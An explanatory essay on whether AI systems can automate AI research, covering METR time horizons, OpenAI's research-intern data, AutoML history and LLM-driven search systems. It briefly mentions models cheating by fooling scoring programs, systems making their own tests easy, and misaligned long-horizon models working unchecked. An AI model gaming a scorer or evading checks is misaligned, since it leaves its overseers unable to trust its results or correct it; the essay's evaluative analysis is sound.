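Some work is hard to classify as either engineering or research. Suppose a person asks an AI system to make a training run faster and leaves the details to it. The system finds that the chips are idle while waiting for data, and it removes the wait. This is engineering, because the program still performs the same calculation and produces the same model.

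Next, the system stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. The chips work faster, but rounding changes the trained model slightly. Someone has to check whether this does any harm, and a small experiment may not reveal a problem that appears only in a large run. Finally, the system invents a new optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its settings, and the model learns as much in fewer steps. This new training method would be a research result if a person had found it.

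Something like this last step has already happened among people. In 2024, programmers were competing to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time. One of them, Keller Jordan, set a record with a new optimiser called Muon. The following year, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. The competition was as narrow as an engineering assignment, but its result changed how a company trained one of its largest models.

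Whether work with a precise goal counts as engineering therefore depends on how much of the method the person has left open and who decides whether the evidence is good enough. If the new program must produce the same output as the old one, an automatic check can determine whether it works. But if the system can change the training method, someone must judge whether a gain on a small model will hold at full scale. The system is still an assistant if a person makes that judgement, even though it has contributed a research idea, but it is working at least at the junior-researcher level if it makes the judgement itself.

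OpenAI's KernelGen 1P test requires identical output, so a good score shows engineering skill. Its NanoGPT test fixes only the final accuracy, so a model could do well by removing delays, recombining published tricks or inventing something like Muon. To tell which, OpenAI would have to look at the changes the model made as well as the time it saved. The difference matters because engineering alone cannot make a given calculation run faster than the chips allow, while better methods reduce the amount of calculation needed and have no such obvious limit.

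In A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, a system carried out the later stages of training on a 30-billion-parameter model and measured its results against a public leaderboard. The group calls the result narrow because it covers one benchmark and one base model. The system also completed the process on models of 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but the group does not claim that the output was competitive, since there are no public human results at that size for comparison. Completing the whole process is an engineering achievement, but judging the system's research decisions requires evidence about the quality of its output, which does not yet exist for the larger models.

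### Claiming inability at this level

No frontier developer can now credibly claim that its best model cannot assist with research engineering. To support that claim, a developer would need evidence that the model is of little use, and nothing from 2026 suggests this, although the evidence on how much time models save is poor.

A developer can still make a narrower claim about a particular model, as OpenAI does when it places GPT-6.2 Sol below High. That rating means Sol helps researchers less than a very capable mid-career engineer would, but Sol may still be able to write training code, debug experiments or prepare data. A rating below High therefore wouldn't rule out a catastrophe that required only those abilities.

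For its best models, a developer has to argue either that the catastrophe requires a higher level of research ability or that something other than inability prevents it. OpenAI has begun to make the second argument. Alongside the High rating, it reports wider monitoring for misaligned behaviour and stronger containment during internal training and testing, which are safeguards for a model that can do the work.

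## Doing junior-researcher work, and what task duration says about it

A laboratory expects more from a junior researcher than working code. Suppose a senior colleague asks her to find out whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data helps. He doesn't say what counts as a near-duplicate, which size of model to test or what should improve, so she has to decide these things herself. In the first week, one model's accuracy jumps by twelve points. She suspects a mistake and finds that some test questions had got into the training data. She cancels the large run she had planned and rebuilds the dataset. In the third week, she still remembers which early results came from the faulty version and leaves them out of her write-up.

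An AI system works at the junior-researcher level if it can get a usable result from a task like this with little help. It doesn't have to choose the question or decide what the lab should do with the answer. It also doesn't have to do every part of a new employee's job, which Anthropic's old entry-level researcher threshold required.

In late 2026 the best models were still uneven at this kind of work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. The commentator Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one user's impression,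 but it bears on how well the model can fill the gaps in a vague brief.

Evaluators can't easily score how well a model fills gaps or questions surprising results, so they often measure the length of the tasks it can complete. Longer tasks usually demand more of these abilities, but length is only a rough measure of them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

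METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task's length is four hours, the square root of 2 × 8. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

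An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's staff review suspicious runs for cheating and change the scores where necessary. Finally, METR fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty.

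That last assumption is only roughly right. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without making it, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, METR's assumption fits fairly well. Frontier models' horizons are now past that range, so they can no longer gain from it.

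The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works on it. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Claude Mythos Preview on longer tasks

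METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. These two points are enough to draw the model's curve of success rate against task length.

At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and at 50% they are 1 to 1. So the odds fall by a factor of 4 as the task grows from 3.1 hours to 16:

*b* = ln 4 / ln(16 / 3.1) ≈ 0.84

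For a 40-hour task, about a working week, (40/16)^0.84 is about 2.2, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.2), or roughly 32%. For a 160-hour task, about a working month, 10^0.84 is about 7, so the chance of success is roughly 12%.

Both percentages are extrapolations beyond the tasks METR tested, and they are calculated from a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the percentages would rise to 41% and 22%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the 80% horizon from the chart as 4 hours, which would lower the percentages to 29% and 9%.

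A different kind of curve would change the result for the longest tasks far more. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, so that its chance of success halves with every 16 hours of work. It would still complete about 18% of 40-hour tasks, but only about 0.1% of 160-hour tasks, because 160 hours is ten halvings. A developer could put the model's success rate on month-long tasks at one in eight or one in a thousand, depending on the curve it chose. Only tests on tasks of that length could show which estimate is closer.

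### What changes when a task takes a week

Mistakes build up over a long task. If a system mislabels a dataset on Monday, every experiment it runs on that dataset for the rest of the week is suspect. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives this as a reason to measure duration, since agents often had the skill for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

People can prevent much of this by checking the work often. On the curve for Mythos Preview, the chance of success on a one-hour task is about 91%. If an engineer splits a week's project into 40 one-hour pieces and checks each one, she should expect to repair three or four of them. The project gets finished, but she has planned it, checked it 40 times and tracked how the pieces fit together. A system that works alone for the week has to do all of that itself.

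Task duration therefore helps distinguish assistance from junior-researcher work. A model with a short horizon can be very productive if someone checks it often, while one with a long horizon can work without most of those checks. A misaligned model with a long horizon would therefore have longer stretches in which nobody looked at its work.

### Where task length misleads

Most of METR's tasks are much tidier than research, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A model can therefore have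 a long time horizon and still produce work that a senior researcher would reject.

The human times are also a problem, because METR's professionals come to each task without an employee's background and so are slower than someone who knows the project. A task that METR counts as 16 hours long might take an insider much less time. Naam says the gap could be up to tenfold.

There are also few long tasks. The current set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more when METR (2026) released it in January, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with this set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts, which METR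 leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic curve almost guarantees steady exponential growth, because each extra task a new model solves raises its time horizon by a similar factor. That is a fair reason not to treat the trend as a law of nature, but newer models still had to solve more tasks for the horizon to rise.

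Cheating can make the measured horizon too long or too short. It comes out too long if METR misses a run in which the model fooled the scoring program. It may come out too short if METR catches the run and counts it as a failure, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. The second error matters more to an evaluator who wants to rule out an ability.

Some long projects consist of many short, separate tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Real projects are harder to classify. A study made up of twelve independent week-long experiments would take one person twelve weeks, but a team of twelve could finish it in little more than a week. A model that can do a week's work could finish the study by running twelve copies, even if it would lose track of a single problem after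 two weeks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, therefore considers in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* whether the time a team needs is a better measure of difficulty than the time one person needs.

METR has since tried to deal with some of these problems. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's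 staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Many junior researchers also find it hard to design a useful evaluation from scratch, so these failures don't show that the models are below junior-researcher level. However, a long time horizon on automatically scored tasks is poor evidence of judgement, as the failures demonstrate.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

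OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents evidence, all from the company's own measurements, for the research intern that OpenAI announced in September. OpenAI's definition of the intern covers only well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. It leaves out filling gaps in a vague brief, so the claim is more about task duration than about the other parts of a junior researcher's work.

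OpenAI's case rests partly on its growing internal use of agents, but use alone doesn't show that agents can finish a project. For more direct evidence, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents would take a person, and whether the agents succeeded. It excluded uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

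A person who intervenes once in an eight-hour task does far less than one who writes the code, and supervisors help human interns too. But if an agent often needs help within a single working day, its successes are weak evidence that it could work alone for several days.

In November the company published rates for success without help in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

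| Estimated human time | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates depended heavily on the kind of work. Working alone, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives OpenAI's rates for answering technical questions (72%) and building the environments in which models train or take tests (29%). It reports the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they began to delegate harder tasks, the table understates the progress.

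The October rates are well below what a dependable intern would achieve. They are also for tasks of at most eight hours, while OpenAI's definition covers tasks that take a few days. But the definition requires only that the system "can" carry out such tasks, and if a few successes are enough to meet it, the claim is believable.

Naam is much more sceptical about the same kind of data. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that convert general benchmark scores into METR-style horizons are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

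Part of this gap arises because METR times outsiders doing the work, while OpenAI's classifier estimates how long the work would take. Naam had also already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Some of that allowance is too generous for a test of junior-researcher ability, because handling ambiguous requests is part of the job.

The choice of success rate matters at least as much as the yardstick. A rough calculation from OpenAI's table puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The calculation treats each band as one task length and fits the kind of curve METR uses. So the agents may have learned to do many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. A company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised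 should care about the 80% figure, but a company claiming inability can't rely on it, because the same agents complete a third of tasks that would take a person most of a day.

### What limit would support an inability claim

Saying that a model cannot do junior-researcher work means that it practically never succeeds, so a 50% horizon below 40 hours is not enough to support the claim. A model with a horizon just under 40 hours would succeed on almost half of week-long tasks. Even a 12.5% success rate can be useful to someone with enough computing power. If ten copies attempt the same task and their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 74% of the time (1 − 0.875¹⁰). In practice the chances aren't independent, as GPT-5's consistent failures on some tasks show. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, though a program can often do this when the research has a measurable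 goal.

A more defensible limit is a success rate below 5% on 40-hour research tasks, after the developer has given the model good tools and several attempts. Forty hours is near the bottom of a level defined by days or weeks of work, and 5% allows for some lucky successes. The 5% figure is a judgement, and a cautious developer might want it lower. If success falls with task length as it does for Mythos Preview, a 5% limit corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 1 hour 15 minutes, and a 10% limit to about three hours.

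Frontier models passed the stricter limit in 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Mythos Preview's 16 hours is far beyond both limits. A developer therefore could not use METR's figures to claim that a current frontier model cannot do junior-researcher work, but could still make the claim for a much weaker model.

If a developer insisted on a looser limit, models would soon exceed it, because horizons on METR's original chart have been doubling about every four months. The following table starts from Mythos Preview's figures in spring 2026 and includes the older doubling time of seven months for comparison.

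| Limit on the time horizon | Reached after, if horizons double every 4 months | Reached after, if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success | 5 months | 9 months |
| 160 hours at 50% success | 13 months | 23 months |
| 40 hours at 80% success | 15 months | 26 months |
| 160 hours at 80% success | 23 months | 40 months |

At the faster rate, models would have passed 40 hours at 50% success around the end of summer 2026, and sooner if Mythos Preview's true horizon was longer than 16 hours. This projection applies to successive models, since a finished model's horizon grows only if someone gives it better tools, so a developer that makes a claim about one model would have to repeat the tests for the next.

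*METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. But forecasters have been too cautious before. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra recalls that her median forecast for the end of 2026 was a 50% horizon of 24 hours, when the best model had one of about five hours. The next model in that series came out two and a half months after its predecessor, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

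Even a large measurement error would make little difference to when models reach each limit. If every horizon were really shorter by ErnestScribbler's full factor of 2.3, models would reach each limit about five months later at the faster rate.

A developer could still try to show that its model lacks the other abilities of a junior researcher, whatever its time horizon. It would need to test the model on long tasks with vague briefs and planted errors, and have people judge the results. Hong's test at Epoch AI is a step toward such an evaluation. But a model that falls below an employee's standard may still occasionally produce a usable result, and the developer would have to show how rarely that happens.

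## AutoML and architecture search: automation inside a space people define

Automated machine learning (AutoML) programs make design choices for a machine learning system, such as how many layers it has or how fast it learns. They took over this work from researchers years before AI agents could do useful coding. From 2016, they designed neural networks that rivalled the best human designs, yet no runaway improvement followed. A developer could cite this history as evidence that automating part of AI research is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on why the improvement stayed modest.

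### How architecture search works

A neural network's architecture is the plan of its layers and the connections between them. Neural architecture search, the best-known branch of AutoML, has three parts, which *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) describes for tuning methods in general. The search space is the set of designs the program may consider. The search strategy determines which of them it tries. The performance estimate measures how good each design is, usually by its accuracy on data kept out of training.

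Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their program repeated four steps:

1. A small network called the controller chose the settings of each layer: the height, width and number of its filters, which are small pattern detectors that scan the image.
2. The program built the resulting network and trained it on 45,000 images.
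3. It measured the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images.
4. It adjusted the controller to make the choices behind accurate networks more likely.

Zoph and Le allowed four options for each of the three settings, so a layer could take 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 forms and a 15-layer network could take 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, before counting the connections between layers. The program tried 12,800 networks, training 800 at a time on 800 chips. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that this took three to four weeks, equivalent to roughly 50 years on a single chip.

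The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design and 3.46% for the best human design in the comparison. But the search alone produced a network with a 4.47% error rate. Zoph and Le lowered that to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer themselves.

### Cheaper search and the random baseline

Evolutionary methods replaced the controller with a population of designs. They make small random changes to the better designs and discard the weaker ones. One such method produced AmoebaNet, which had an error of 2.55% and took 3,150 chip-days to find. Training each candidate from scratch took most of that time.

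Weight sharing removed most of this computation. The program trains one large network that contains every candidate, and each candidate takes its numerical settings (weights) from that network. DARTS, a gradient-based method, also gives every optional part an adjustable strength, tunes the strengths during training and keeps the strongest parts. It reached an error of 2.76% in about 5 chip-days, less than 1/600 of the chip time AmoebaNet needed.

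Li and Talwalkar then tested how much the search strategy contributed. They kept DARTS's search space and the shared weights but picked designs at random. Their best design had an average error of 2.85%, against 2.78% when they reran DARTS with about the same amount of compute. On a language task, random search did slightly better than DARTS, although a second random run did slightly worse.

If random choices do nearly as well as a sophisticated strategy, the strategy can't explain much of the quality. The shared weights explain some of it, because they let the program compare thousands of designs with little compute. The rest probably came from the search space, although Li and Talwalkar did not isolate its effect. DARTS's designers had already decided that the network would be a small block repeated 20 times, made from a handful of operations known to work on images. Even a random design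 from that space is a reasonable network. This won't be true of every space, and Zoph and Le had found their controller clearly better than random search in theirs.

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues at Google tried to remove most of the human design from the search. They replaced ready-made layers with basic mathematical operations and let evolution build whole learning algorithms from empty programs. The search rediscovered small neural networks and the standard method of training them, and later some known refinements. Search could work in a much wider space, but on small tasks it mostly recovered what people already knew, and people still supplied the tasks and the scoring method.

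### Language models as the search strategy

Language models can propose changes as code, so the search is not limited to a fixed set of options. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models rewrite the better programs in a population and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Google Cloud reports the gains from using it inside the company. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. Fortune (2026) describes a run of 700 experiments over two days.

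Researchers at Amazon developed A-Evolve-Training, the system that carried out the later training of the 30-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. It worked in four rounds with eight agents in each (Shi, He and colleagues, *A-Evolve-Training*, 2026). One agent reran the original recipe to measure random variation, while the other seven tried different changes.

| System | What it changed | Reported gain | What people set |
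|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including Google's data-centre scheduling and a kernel used in Gemini | 0.7% of Google's computing power recovered; Gemini's training time cut by 1% | The problem, the starting program and usually the evaluator |
| autoresearch | The training code of a small language model | 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster | The score, the data and the five-minute limit |
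| A-Evolve-Training | The data and code for the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model | A leaderboard score of 0.86, up from 0.80; the best human entry scored 0.87 | The starting model and code, the evaluation and the rule that the leaderboard decides |

These gains don't show that a language model searches better than older software. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on the autoresearch task, giving each 24 hours of chip time and three runs. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's starting code scored 0.991. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 cut this to 0.9770 by editing the code, and a classical tuning method that uses no language model cut it to 0.9768 by adjusting 14 settings. This is effectively a tie, because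 the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 stepped in on about 30% of a classical method's trials. Opus 4.6 has since been replaced by stronger models, so the tie may not hold for current agents.

In the same experiments, an agent using a smaller open model did better with a wider search space. It barely improved on the starting code when Ferreira and colleagues restricted it to the 14 settings, scoring 0.9904 (lower is better), but reached 0.9814 when it could rewrite the code.

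Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found a modern counterpart to Li and Talwalkar's result. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, they compared an elaborate open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve with a simple method that prompts a language model for programs and shows it a random selection of its earlier working ones. The simple method matched or beat the elaborate one on six of the nine. On one problem, which asks for the lowest provable bound, AlphaEvolve had improved the published figure from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method they tried reached 0.3482. This human reformulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

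### Why the gains did not compound

Runaway improvement requires each round's product to make the next round more productive. Zoph and Le's search produced an image classifier, which was no use for designing networks. It also found a component for language networks that outperformed the standard one. Their controller used the standard component, so in principle they could have upgraded the controller with the new one. But most of the computation went into training the candidate networks, and the later success of random search suggests that a slightly better controller would have saved little of it.

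AlphaEvolve does complete the loop, because it runs on Gemini models and has made Gemini's training faster. The effect is small because AlphaEvolve improved only one part of the process. It made the kernel 23% faster, which cut the kernel's running time by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23). If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of the total (0.01/0.19), and even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more. To double the speed of training, Google would need about 69 successive savings of 1% each, and most would have to come from other parts of the process.

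In A-Evolve-Training, the leaderboard score rose by 0.02 in each of the first two rounds and by 0.01 in each of the last two. Every round started from the original model and code. The agents passed on lessons about what to try, but the improved model did not help run the next round.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, considers such experiments a poor guide to recursive self-improvement. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* he says that programs have refined their own performance for decades, but that doing the research needed to create a more powerful successor is much harder. He adds that such a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. The hardware requirement may be too strict for AI research, since a laboratory could make rapid progress on existing chips for some time.

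### Optimising an objective and choosing one

Each of these systems searches a space *S* for the design *x* with the highest score *f*(*x*). No search can exceed the highest score available in *S*, and a high score is useful only if *f* measures something worth having. Choosing *f* is part of research direction.

In their published instructions to the code-editing agent, Ferreira and colleagues call it "an autonomous ML researcher" and allow it to change anything in the training script, but they also tell it to minimise one number. The agent does not decide whether that number is a good guide to building better language models.

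Deciding how to score solutions can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. An evaluator that leaves out a constraint will reward programs that violate it.

A-Evolve-Training is a harder case because the system changed what it was trying to maximise. It tested candidates on an internal set of problems, and in early rounds higher internal scores went with higher places on the public leaderboard. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score from 0.84 to 0.93, partly by training heavily on equation puzzles, where the model had looked weakest, but the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. When one agent reduced the share of equation puzzles in the training data, the model got worse at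 them but its leaderboard score didn't fall. The system then told the next round's agents to look for changes that improved the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. The internal score dropped to 0.89, and the leaderboard score reached its highest value.

Shi and colleagues call this discovery rather than optimisation, because the system "changed what counted as evidence". But people had written rules that the system could not alter, and under those rules the leaderboard was already the final measure and a gap between the two scores was already a warning. The system rejected a poor proxy for its objective without changing the objective itself.

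It was still good work, similar to what a junior researcher does when she distrusts a surprising result. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the finding comes from one unreplicated campaign. The system also used the leaderboard to guide each round, so its final score is not a fully independent test.

### Whether language models remove the limit

AutoML's history is arguably no guide to language models. Zoph and Le's controller could never use an operation missing from their list. To try a larger space, they added two functions by hand and ran the search again. A language model can write new operations itself, so its search space can be anything that code can express. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) treats this ability as the test of a research agent's value, since an agent that only adjusts numbers within a fixed architecture offers little beyond the older tools.

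Some systems can also revise how they judge their progress. *EvoTrainer* (2026) presents a system that rewrites the diagnostic tools guiding its training decisions, and carries memory and reusable skills from one version to the next. It beat a human-engineered training setup by 4.39 points on a software engineering test. Shi and colleagues instead froze the starting code and evaluation, after an earlier design in which specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work had failed. Gideoni and colleagues found that people usually design the search space and evaluation by hand, but this doesn't prove that a model couldn't design them.

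The performance estimate is the hardest part to hand over to a system, because a system that writes its own test can succeed by making the test easy. A-Evolve-Training detected that its internal score was misleading only because it had an outside leaderboard score to compare it with. Without the leaderboard, it would have chosen the recipe that scored 0.93 internally over the better one. In METR's November 2026 tests, models designed useless evaluations, which also suggests that this part still needs people.

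However, a laboratory already has many trustworthy measures, such as how long a training run takes or how well a model predicts unseen text. A model that could widen the search space might make large gains on these without choosing an objective. A developer that cites AutoML's history would therefore have to show that its model can't widen the space, not merely that people have kept it narrow. The developer could test this by giving the model the original version of Gideoni and colleagues' problem, with no hint that a better formulation exists, and seeing whether it reformulates the problem before it starts to search.

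## Setting research direction

People chose the score that each of those automated searches maximised, and that choice was part of setting the research direction. Suppose a team has a thousand chips for a month and a model that makes too many mistakes on long documents. The team's leader must make several kinds of decision.

- Which question to study. The model's mistakes in writing code might matter more.
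- Which experiment to run next. Better training data and a new architecture could both help, and the team can't test everything at once.
- When to stop. Two weeks without a gain may mean that the idea is wrong, or that someone implemented it badly.
- Which result to trust. A gain of four points on a small model may vanish on a large one.
- How to divide the computing power. Chips that are busy confirming one result can't test new ideas.

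An AI system can propose experiments, rank them by promise, or decide which ones to run. Deciding means committing the team's time and chips to some experiments and giving up the others. In the experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems ranked pairs of ideas and sometimes beat experts, but they did not have to commit any resources to the idea they ranked higher.

Deciding takes permission as well as skill, but only a lack of skill supports an inability claim.

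### Why researchers expected people to keep this work longest

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers which parts of their work AI might take over within five years. They disagreed widely about the pace. Two expected agents that could carry out experiments from a plain-language description, while one thought even a 20–50% productivity gain was extremely optimistic. But all eight expected engineering to account for most of the automation.

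One reason was how they spent their time. They described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as slow. If planning takes 10% of a project's time, a tool that does all the planning saves at most that 10%, but bad planning can waste the other 90%. A laboratory therefore has little to gain by handing planning to a system it doesn't trust.

The researchers also thought AI was weak at open-ended planning and at anything new. One gave the example of telling an agent to raise a model's score from 75% to 80% and letting it work out how. Another asked what to conclude when an agent reports that a method failed, since the method may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake. It is also hard to get feedback on a choice of research question. A program can check a kernel's output in seconds, but a research question may take months to produce results, and the laboratory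 never finds out what a different choice would have produced.

So far they have been right about the order in which AI would gain these abilities, but they underestimated the pace. Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon be able to implement well-defined experiments and fix difficult bugs without help, and agents were doing much of that work within two years. Their expectation that AI would take longer still to set research direction is therefore weak evidence about when it will happen. Anthropic also describes a future in which people keep control of direction while a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes it is on this path.

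In June 2026 Epoch AI, which had conducted the interviews, tried to list the tasks that make up AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation. It describes researchers' work too vaguely to be much help, with entries such as analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories, and its staff rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

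Epoch AI's list of tasks has no single entry for research direction. Epoch AI separated tasks if AI might automate them at different times, and it divided work that requires "taste" especially finely because people disagree about it. Deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe is one such task. A system could therefore rate highly on some decisions about direction and poorly on others. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. A list of what people do now would also miss progress that AI made by a quite different route.

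### Two open questions, two rejections

Most tests of AI research give the agent a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions without one. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Researchers who wrote those papers, and had worked on the same questions for months, graded the agents' results as conference submissions.

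Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and chips for experiments. The agents did all the engineering except for one software fault that people had to fix. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

Both authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents then tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated artificially, and gave up the ones that failed. Small tests easily miss real effects. If a test would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that runs it once will abandon a correct idea 70% of the time.

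The agents also settled on an approach far too early. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and, with more than 100 hours left, wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap", since the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every signal would fail. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

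Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and found many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. When an outside AI reviewing tool was more generous about the early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to train better research agents. They can't tell whether these reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about them.

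A second run on the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced much the same failures, so it is less likely that the first software caused them. The second agent did find a dataset with real changes in it, but it spent its whole model budget in just over two days and had little left to test its chosen method at scale.

Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. If that were the true rate and the two attempts were independent, both would fail 49% of the time (0.7²). Two failed papers are therefore too few to distinguish reliably between a model that never succeeds and one that succeeds in 30% of its attempts.

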